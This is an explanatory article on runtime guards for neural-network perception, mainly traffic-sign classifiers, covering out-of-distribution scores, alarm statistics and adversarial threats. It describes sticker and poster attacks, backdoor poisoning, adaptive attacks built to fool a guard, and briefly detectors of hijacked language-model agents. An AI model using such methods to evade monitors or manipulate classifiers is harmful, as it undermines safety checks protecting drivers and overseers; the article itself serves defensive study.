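# Runtime guards against out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations

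## What a runtime guard is and what it has to stop

A runtime guard is a check that runs whenever a trained machine-learning model is in use. It examines the model's input, internal computations or output, or the action that follows, and then accepts, repairs or rejects the result. Engineers also call these guards monitors, wrappers or safeguards. Most of the research concerns neural networks that interpret camera images, because cars, aircraft and robots depend on them and misreading an image can lead to injury.

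Guards exist because a neural network returns an answer to any input of the right size, even a meaningless one. Its test accuracy holds for inputs that resemble the training examples. Inputs from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the network often answers them with high confidence. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits. The network assigned a probability of 0.95 or more to some digit for around 4,000 of the pictures.

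Vulnerability to adversarial perturbations became widely known in 2013. These are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a model err. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits two groups with independently finding that an optimisation procedure can compute them. Both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations take a model away from the data it learned from, and both can reach a vehicle through the same camera. Researchers have traditionally studied them separately, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Data*.

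### One sign through a guarded classifier

A car in Germany might use a detector to find and crop traffic signs in images from its forward camera, and a classifier to identify them. In this example, the classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of sign, the number in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset that much of this literature relies on.

Before the classifier runs, the guard checks whether the model was designed for the current situation. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper of this sort for German road signs. It can use the GPS position to judge whether the car is still in the model's intended region. It also takes account of rain, darkness, haze, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign or lens, and a steamed-up lens. A decision tree sorts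 these conditions into groups with similar error rates, and the wrapper gives each output an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A cruder guard could use the same measurements to accept or reject each frame before it reaches the classifier.

Suppose the frame passes and the classifier returns "speed limit 80". The guard then checks a postcondition on the answer, such as whether earlier frames of the same sign gave the same reading or whether the image looks like other images of an 80 sign. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) uses a statistical test for the second check. The system compares the image with training examples of the predicted class and passes the resulting p-value to a model of the overall risk. It has to use the predicted class because the true class is unknown at runtime. Cheng and colleagues regard this lack of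 ground truth as the main difference from conventional runtime checking. An ordinary software monitor can read the state of the system and compare it with a rule, whereas a perception monitor must infer errors from a second sensor, from physical or other domain knowledge, from consistency over time or from the way the network reached its decision.

If the checks pass, the guard accepts the reading and the car acts on the limit. If they fail, the guard may attempt a repair, for instance by waiting for the next frame and combining several readings of the same sign. If the repair also fails, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler behaviour that the designers trust. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a minimal version, the "uncertainty supervisor", which replaces the network's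 value with a worst-case default when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. In the paper's example, one car follows another, and the default is the highest tyre grip the leading car could have, which gives its shortest possible stopping distance.

The same order of steps also appears outside driving. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks preconditions, calls a language model, checks postconditions and allows a capped number of repair attempts. The layer can optionally return the raw output after a failed check so that the program keeps running on a best-effort basis, which would be a bad idea in a car.

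Software engineers call the pair of conditions a contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes it as $C = (A, G)$, where $A$ is what the component may assume about its inputs and $G$ is what it must guarantee about its outputs whenever $A$ holds. A component satisfies the contract if $A \Rightarrow G$. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes the assumption as what the environment must supply. For the sign classifier, $A$ might be "the car is in Germany, the lens is clean, and the sign belongs to one of the 43 classes", and $G$ might be "the label is correct".

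The implication is true whenever $A$ is false, so a classifier can meet its contract and still output anything on a Norwegian moose sign. A guard therefore has to check $A$ while the car is moving, though it can check only part of $A$ directly. GPS can show whether the car is in Germany, but no instrument can detect whether the sign belongs to the 43 classes or whether the label is correct. For those clauses the guard tests a stand-in, such as similarity to the training images, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the differences between the stand-in and the clause.

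*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by where they look for such stand-ins: in the network's inputs, its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer) or its outputs. According to the survey, input monitors catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtle ones. Activation monitors give more insight into the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple and need no access to the network's interior, but the network's false confidence can mislead them, as in the clothing experiment. Of the sixteen methods the survey lists, four address adversarial inputs, and only one, a traffic-sign system that combines several monitors, covers adversarial inputs, OOD inputs and errors on familiar data.

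Where a guard takes its measurements also limits what we can infer from an alarm. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study runway detection for landing aircraft. They check the operating conditions and the input's resemblance to the training data before the model runs, and check for signs of model failure afterward. They argue that activations and outputs mix information about the image with information about how the model interpreted it. An alarm based on either does not show whether the image was unusual or the model misread a normal one.

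### Seven ways to misread a sign

The mildest threat is covariate shift, where the input's appearance changes but its meaning does not. Fog, low sun or a new camera alters every pixel of an 80 speed-limit sign without changing the limit it shows. Whether the classifier still reads the sign correctly depends on the model and the density of the fog, so a guard that rejects every foggy frame will discard many correct readings.

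When an input belongs to a class the model wasn't built to recognise, rejecting it doesn't discard a correct classification. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a sign recogniser with 41 classes that encountered a large directional board belonging to none of them. The system correctly labelled the board "unknown" with 91% confidence. A classifier without that option has to misclassify such an input as one of its existing classes.

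A network can also make ordinary errors, such as reading a speed limit sign as a stop sign even though the sign is clean, the light is good and the class is familiar. Groß and colleagues use this failure to define their uncertainty estimate. Schotschneider and colleagues trace such errors to overfitting, too little network capacity or training data without enough variety. A guard that measures distance from the training data can't detect these errors, because the inputs lie in the middle of that data.

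The remaining threats need somebody who wants the misreading. In the classical case the attacker starts from a normal image $x$ with true label $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, whose size may not exceed a budget $\varepsilon$. The worst permitted change is the one that maximises the loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

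Here $f$ is the classifier and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, a rule for measuring size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets every pixel of the 80 sign change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for deep networks in general, so attackers approximate it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings the size of $\delta$ back to at most $\varepsilon$ if it has gone over, and repeats.

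A sticker on a stop sign exceeds that budget. It covers few pixels, but it can change them by any amount, and anyone can see it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier report a class the attackers had chosen. This worked in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

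Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial vehicle models against published attacks that hide a sign from the detector. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, vehicle and substitute model, 28 had no effect, yet the success rate against certain functions reached 100%. The attacks often failed partly because a car that has detected a sign retains the result until it passes the sign, so a hiding sticker must work at every moment when a detection could occur. This memory also helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, since a single false detection is enough.

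Making a sign appear requires a different kind of input. Wang and colleagues describe whole-sign posters, which can cover a real sign or stand where there is none. A poster by an empty roadside is close to an unrestricted crafted input, because there was no original sign from which to measure $\delta$ or to which a limit of $\varepsilon$ could apply. A defence whose guarantee covers changes up to $\varepsilon$ therefore offers no protection from it.

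Finally, the model may be corrupted before it reaches the car. In what NIST calls backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a pattern to some of the training samples and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. Suppose a few hundred stop signs in the training set carried a small yellow square and the label "speed limit 80". The network would read normal stop signs correctly and pass its acceptance tests, but it would read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. A guard that learns what is normal from the same poisoned set may miss the attack, because that set includes stop signs with yellow squares.

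### What the attacker knows, and the option of a sturdier model

Any claim that a guard stops attacks needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. NIST classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also craft the input on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target, as Wang and colleagues did when they used publicly available models to attack closed commercial systems.

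For guards, one more piece of knowledge matters: whether the attacker knows that the guard is there. An adaptive attack takes the guard into account and aims to fool it together with the model. If the guard computes an anomaly score $g$ and rejects everything above a threshold $\tau$, the adaptive attacker solves the earlier problem with one more condition:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

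Adding a guard can only reduce the set of inputs that work for an attacker, so it never makes the attack on the model easier. How much harder it makes the attack has to be measured, and published detectors have a poor record.

Real attackers sometimes use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Crude attacks like these may be far more common than optimised ones, and a guard needs to handle both.

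The alternative to guarding a model is to make the model harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by computing perturbed copies of the training images during training and teaching the network their correct labels. This amounts to minimising, over the parameters $\theta$, the average worst-case loss $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big]$, a formulation that *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) credits to Madry and colleagues. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences and lists reduced accuracy as a drawback.

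When hardening works, the network reads the altered 80 sign as an 80 sign. A guard leaves the network unchanged and determines only whether the car may rely on its answer. At best, the guard replaces a wrong answer with no answer or a cautious default. However, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) lists "failure to produce any output" as a separate hazard in its analysis of sign recogniser failures, because the car may then ignore a sign that matters.

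In return, the guard can handle inputs that have no correct label. An adversarially trained network with 43 classes still assigns the directional board to one of those classes. A guard that leaves the network unmodified also requires no retraining and, as Schotschneider and colleagues point out, preserves any existing certification.

### Counting alarms

Nearly every guard computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad inputs that the guard rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. To compare guards without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a random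 anomalous input receives a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A guard in service runs at one threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, so papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* counts anomalies as the positives, so an FPR95 of 20% means that a guard that catches 95% of anomalies also rejects 20% of normal inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal inputs as the positives. There, an FPR95 of 20% means that a guard that accepts 95% of normal inputs also accepts 20% of anomalies, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%.

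*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without explanation. Both are still in use, the first in OOD-RL-Bench and the second in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

The definition of a bad input also matters. A guard can be good at detecting foggy frames but do little for safety if the classifier reads most of them correctly. Dario and colleagues therefore count the model's mistakes instead of the anomalies. Their safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images the guard filters out, the residual hazard is the proportion it misses, and the availability cost is the proportion of safe images it rejects.

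None of these rates says how often an alarm is right, because that depends on how rare bad inputs are. Take a million frames of which 100 are anomalous, and a guard with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the 100. It also rejects 1% of the other 999,900 frames, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred is genuine. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is bad, the precision, meaning the share of alarms that are right, is

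$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with an average of six false alarms a minute. Even a perfect detection rate would add only five true alarms. To make half the alarms genuine, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one frame in a hundred to about one in 10,500. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system. In a real car, false alarms would arrive in bursts because successive frames resemble each other. A guard that waits for several suspicious frames in a row therefore changes the calculation, but it also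 reacts later.

Recent measurements show how low a detector's precision can be when the cases it looks for are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that search the records of language-model agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Its precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. The eleven published evaluations they audited had used test sets with 16% to 86% attacks or anomalies. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning, had only 9 unsafe cases in 100. When human judgements of consistency were treated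 as a monitor for these cases, their precision was just 0.27.

A false alarm must therefore cause little disruption. If the fallback is to wait a tenth of a second for another frame, 9,999 false alarms are tolerable, but if it is an emergency stop, they make the guard unusable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets the standard that a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, which is very hard to meet for rare events.

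### Averages and worst cases

All of these rates are averages over a test set, and an average is the right kind of evidence for fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines robustness to natural corruption as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

that is, the accuracy averaged over corruptions $c$ in proportion to how often they occur. Fog does not choose its moment by studying the classifier. If engineers collect enough frames in the weather that the car will meet, the detection rate in the test estimates the rate on the road, and more frames make the estimate tighter. The weak point is $C$. The benchmark approximates it with 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, and a car may meet a 76th.

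For an attacker the average gives way to a minimum. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the model stays correct under the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so a single successful $\delta$ makes the image count as an error. An experiment can prove that such a $\delta$ exists by finding one, but if it finds none, the search may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower, and only a proof can give a lower bound.

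NIST reports that defences have repeatedly looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and it calls for tests against strong adaptive attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise recommends that testers of language models optimise the attack with the defence switched on, because fixed attacks overstate the protection. Yet only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues included attackers who adapt.

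If a guard catches 95% of 1,000 stored adversarial road signs, 50 get through. Had the test used foggy signs instead, 5% would be a fair estimate of how many the guard will miss in similar fog. But an attacker who finds one of the 50 adversarial signs that got through can put copies of it on every road, so the miss rate under attack could be much higher than 5%.

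## Scoring how far an input lies from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector rejects an input when the input's anomaly score $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Engineers rarely have a sample of the anomalies a car will encounter, so they set $\tau$ on normal data alone. They might run the sign classifier on 2,000 images held out from training and set $\tau$ so that 100 of the images score above it. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%, provided the signs on the road resemble those 2,000 images. This procedure does not determine the detection rate, which depends on anomalies the engineers have not seen.

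The four scores described here work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier's earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. Two of the scores use the logits and two use the features.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the probability of the top class. A classifier converts its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, and the score is the largest of them with its sign reversed, so that high values mean "anomalous":

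$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad g_{\text{softmax}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2016. The reasoning is that a network trained to be confident on familiar images should spread its probability over several classes when an image fits none of them. It often doesn't, as the clothing experiment showed, but the score is still useful whenever anomalies generally get lower confidence than normal images.

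Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The energy score keeps it:

$$g_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Training gives a reason to expect that size to be informative. A training step on the usual loss raises the logit of the correct class in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own probability. To first order, this changes the log-sum-exp in proportion to $p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is never negative when the network already ranks the correct class first. Training therefore tends to raise the log-sum-exp on the training images, and with luck on similar ones, but it does not directly raise it on other images.

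Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (6, 1, 0) and another (12, 7, 6). The second set is the first plus 6, so the top probability is about 0.991 for both, but the log-sum-exp is about 6.01 for the first image and 12.01 for the second. An energy detector with a log-sum-exp threshold of 9, which 95% of held-out normal images exceed, rejects the first image and accepts the second. A softmax detector treats them alike at any threshold. A softmax detector can also separate images that an energy detector scores almost the same. The logits (5.3, 5.3, 0), which an image showing two of the known classes could produce, have a log-sum-exp of 6.00, close to the first image's, but a top probability of only 0.50.

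The Mahalanobis score measures distance in the space of features. From the training images, the engineers compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class means. For an image with features $e(x)$, the score is

$$g_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual variation within a class. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within a class, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The score is well founded if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, which is only roughly true of real features.

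Nearest-neighbour distance drops that assumption. The guard scales each feature vector to length 1, giving $\phi(x)$, and measures how far it lies from the $k$-th closest training image:

$$g_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{(k)}(x)\big\|_2$$

With a nearest-neighbour score, day and night pictures of one sign can form two separate clusters without either looking unusual. Using the distance to the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first keeps one stray training image from making nearby inputs look normal, but a large $k$ can make rare classes look abnormal. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a sign that the car was designed to read but that appears in only a few training images. If there are 20 such images and $k$ is 50, the fiftieth neighbour must be an image of some other sign, and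 the guard may well reject a legitimate input.

The scores also differ in how much data a car would have to store. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) sorts detectors by what they need to compute a score. Softmax and energy scores need only the classifier's output. Mahalanobis distance needs labelled training features only once, to compute the means and the covariance. The nearest-neighbour score needs a bank of training features at runtime. For 1.2 million images with 2,048 features each, stored as four-byte numbers, the full bank takes about 10 gigabytes.

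### Results on near and far images

Researchers test these scores by pairing a classifier with images from classes it does not know. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods on shared datasets and reported near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near images show other kinds of object, and the far images show digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, too varied for a clear division by content. There the benchmark's designers grouped the test sets by how hard detectors found them, so the gap between near and far on ImageNet is partly true by construction. The AUROC values for the four scores were:

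| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

No method was best on every benchmark. Among those that need no retraining, ASH did best on ImageNet-1K. It prunes and rescales the features before computing a score. Its AUROC was 0.96 on far images but only 0.78 on near ones, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than all four scores in the table. ASH closed about 70% of the gap between plain softmax and a perfect AUROC on far images, but under 10% on near ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which blurred, foggy or restyled images of known classes count as normal and should pass. All the methods had significant trouble with it, which may limit their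 use in cars that have to drive in fog.

These numbers date from 2023. The benchmark is still in use, but newer tests make near-OOD detection look harder. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for anomalies inside ImageNet's own validation set. Earlier benchmarks took their anomalies from other collections, and a detector can pick up on differences in how the collections were made. The new set consists of 655 images that carry an ImageNet label but belong to none of the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. The team tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, including very large recent ones. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the anomalies.

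The images are in that set because people once mistook them for one of the thousand classes, so they are harder to detect than a random unfamiliar object. But a guard is most needed in such cases, because the classifier is less likely to mistake a sign for an 80 sign if nobody would confuse the two.

Mahalanobis distance, the weakest score in the table, did better in this newer test, where some version of it was the best detector for six of the eight classifiers. The strongest versions scale the features to length 1, and some also subtract the image's distance to the training data as a whole, so that deviations common to all kinds of image count for less. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, that subtraction alone raised the near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 0.55 to 0.77.

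How a network was trained affects detection about as much as the choice of score does. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. The kind of anomaly explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Recipes that raised classification accuracy above the standard network's 76% tended to make detection slightly worse. Several leading detectors were at or near their best on the standard network, where their inventors had probably developed them, so an engineer who retrains a sign classifier with a better recipe can't assume that the old detector still works.

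Gains can also be specific to the anomalies in the test. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* finds that only part of a reported improvement remains when the anomaly dataset changes.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that refining the scores won't fix this. Softmax and energy scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure how unusual the image's features are. A guard has to detect whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on the known classes doesn't require it to learn the features that would reveal this.

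Li and colleagues' clearest example is a network that told aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for distinguishing cats from dogs, and when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A sign classifier that has learned to recognise an animal in a red triangle could fail in the same way, giving a Norwegian moose sign nearly the same features as a German deer sign. This particular confusion is harmless, but others may not be.

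Logits are computed from the features, so they have this problem too, along with two others. The first is that the network can be unsure about a normal image. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, and when Li and colleagues compared those with anomalous images, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The second is that the network can be confident about an anomalous image. All the logit scores Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of the anomalies, averaged over 14 networks and three sets of anomalies. With the same kind of threshold, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source.

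Krumpl and colleagues measured how far the softmax score mixes doubt about the label with novelty. Softmax separated anomalies from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified normal images with only 0.677. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.891 and 0.840 on the same comparisons. Softmax was better at picking out the misclassified images among normal ones, scoring 0.848 against 0.632 for nearest-neighbour distance. Misreading a clean, familiar sign puts a car in as much danger as meeting an unknown one, so a score that responds to both may be useful in a guard. The critique therefore matters less in practice, at least for softmax, though its point about novelty still holds.

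To find out how much of the failure lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues built oracles, linear classifiers trained to separate the features of normal images from those of anomalies. They trained one for each combination of four ImageNet-trained networks and three sets of anomalies. No real guard could do this, because it would need the anomalies in advance. Even with this advantage, the oracles could not fully separate the harder anomalies from normal images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate what a linear one can't, but a detector that has never seen an anomaly is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

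The oracle nonetheless did much better than the actual scores, so the scores left a good deal of useful information unused. A second experiment showed why. It used the anomalies to select 32 to 256 directions in feature space for measuring Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformer networks, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one set of anomalies made detection of the others worse. Designers have to choose a guard's directions before they know which anomalies it will meet, and they can't determine from normal data which directions will matter.

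### The usual remedies

An obvious remedy is to show the network some anomalies during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss, which teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a set of outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training with this loss raised the AUROC on near images from 0.88 to 0.95 for CIFAR-10. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the gain on near images was less than 0.02, and the result on far images fell slightly. The CIFAR-10 test also favored this method because the outliers came from ImageNet categories, and one of the two near test sets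 was a different selection of ImageNet categories.

Li and colleagues confirm that outlier exposure helps detect most unfamiliar classes, but it did not help their CIFAR-10 network detect handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Their more serious objection is that it lowers the network's confidence on too many inputs. Accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. In a sign classifier, the guard would reject unknown signs more reliably, but the classifier would misread more known signs in bad weather.

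Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It later recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Some researchers instead measure how much several plausible networks disagree, for example by training an ensemble. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network is right. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data, and with unlimited normal data it would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detector got worse as the training set grew.

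Li and colleagues acknowledge that bigger networks with more training data help, but they object that improvement is very slow on images near the training data. For the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on the hardest anomalies was still over 5%, and the best practical score remained well short of the oracle. They also noticed that detection improved sharply for networks whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those anomalies came. Some of the benefit of scale may therefore come from having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. That exposure is a good way to protect a car, but it makes the results a poor test of how a detector handles novelty.

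The remaining alternative is to drop the classifier and train a generative model, which learns the probability density $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ of normal inputs. Rejecting inputs of low density sounds like exactly what a guard should do. But if a share $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, the odds that a given input is one of them are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}$$

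and the generative model supplies only the denominator of the last fraction. If anomalies were spread evenly over all possible inputs, the numerator would be constant and low density would be the right criterion. In general it isn't.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data is also centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although −2 is almost certainly normal. Its AUROC is about 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data very badly, but larger numbers then always get higher anomaly scores, and the AUROC rises to about 0.921, the highest any detector can reach here.

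The same conflict appears with real images. Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model of the features. Li and colleagues deliberately degraded its covariance matrix by blending it with the identity matrix, and detection improved steadily. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, was very poor at detecting textures after training on ImageNet. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

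Defenders of density models sometimes test for typicality instead of density. In a high-dimensional bell curve, the centre has the highest density, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from it, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A typicality test based on that distance therefore rejects the centre. Li and colleagues reply that a test based on the average coordinate would accept it, because typical samples also have an average close to 0. Designers again have to choose which property to test based on the anomalies they expect.

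### Replies from other researchers

Direct replies to the argument from people who build detectors are hard to find. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses it by name and largely supports it. Across 19 experiments on seven datasets, a classifier trained with labelled anomalies distinguished normal from anomalous inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only to normal data did not match that performance.

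Balachandran adds that some failures come from faulty tests. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below guessing, because the benchmark treated memos as anomalies even though the network had trained on memos. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no other contaminated test. One pair showed the warning sign, but only because it was difficult. Contaminated tests are therefore a poor explanation for the weak near-OOD results in general.

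Other work disputes the critique indirectly, by looking for information outside the features that most scores use. Networks average each feature over the whole image just before the final layer. *Catalyst* (2026) computes statistics from the values before averaging, uses them to scale existing scores, and reports consistent improvements. The oracle experiment measured only the information left after averaging, so these statistics may reduce the error it called "irreducible". They cannot, however, make up for features that the network never learned.

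Models that connect images with text are more promising because they cover far more than the guarded classes. A detector can give such a model the names of things outside the known classes and check whether the image matches one of them better than it matches the known classes. This supplies some of the knowledge about anomalies that Li and colleagues say an ordinary classifier lacks. Rozumnyi and colleagues included such detectors in their test, but every combination still accepted at least 51% of the anomalies.

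### What normal data can teach

The experiments don't settle whether a better algorithm could learn to detect anomalies from normal data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a mathematical question. Li also co-wrote the papers that introduced the energy and nearest-neighbour scores.

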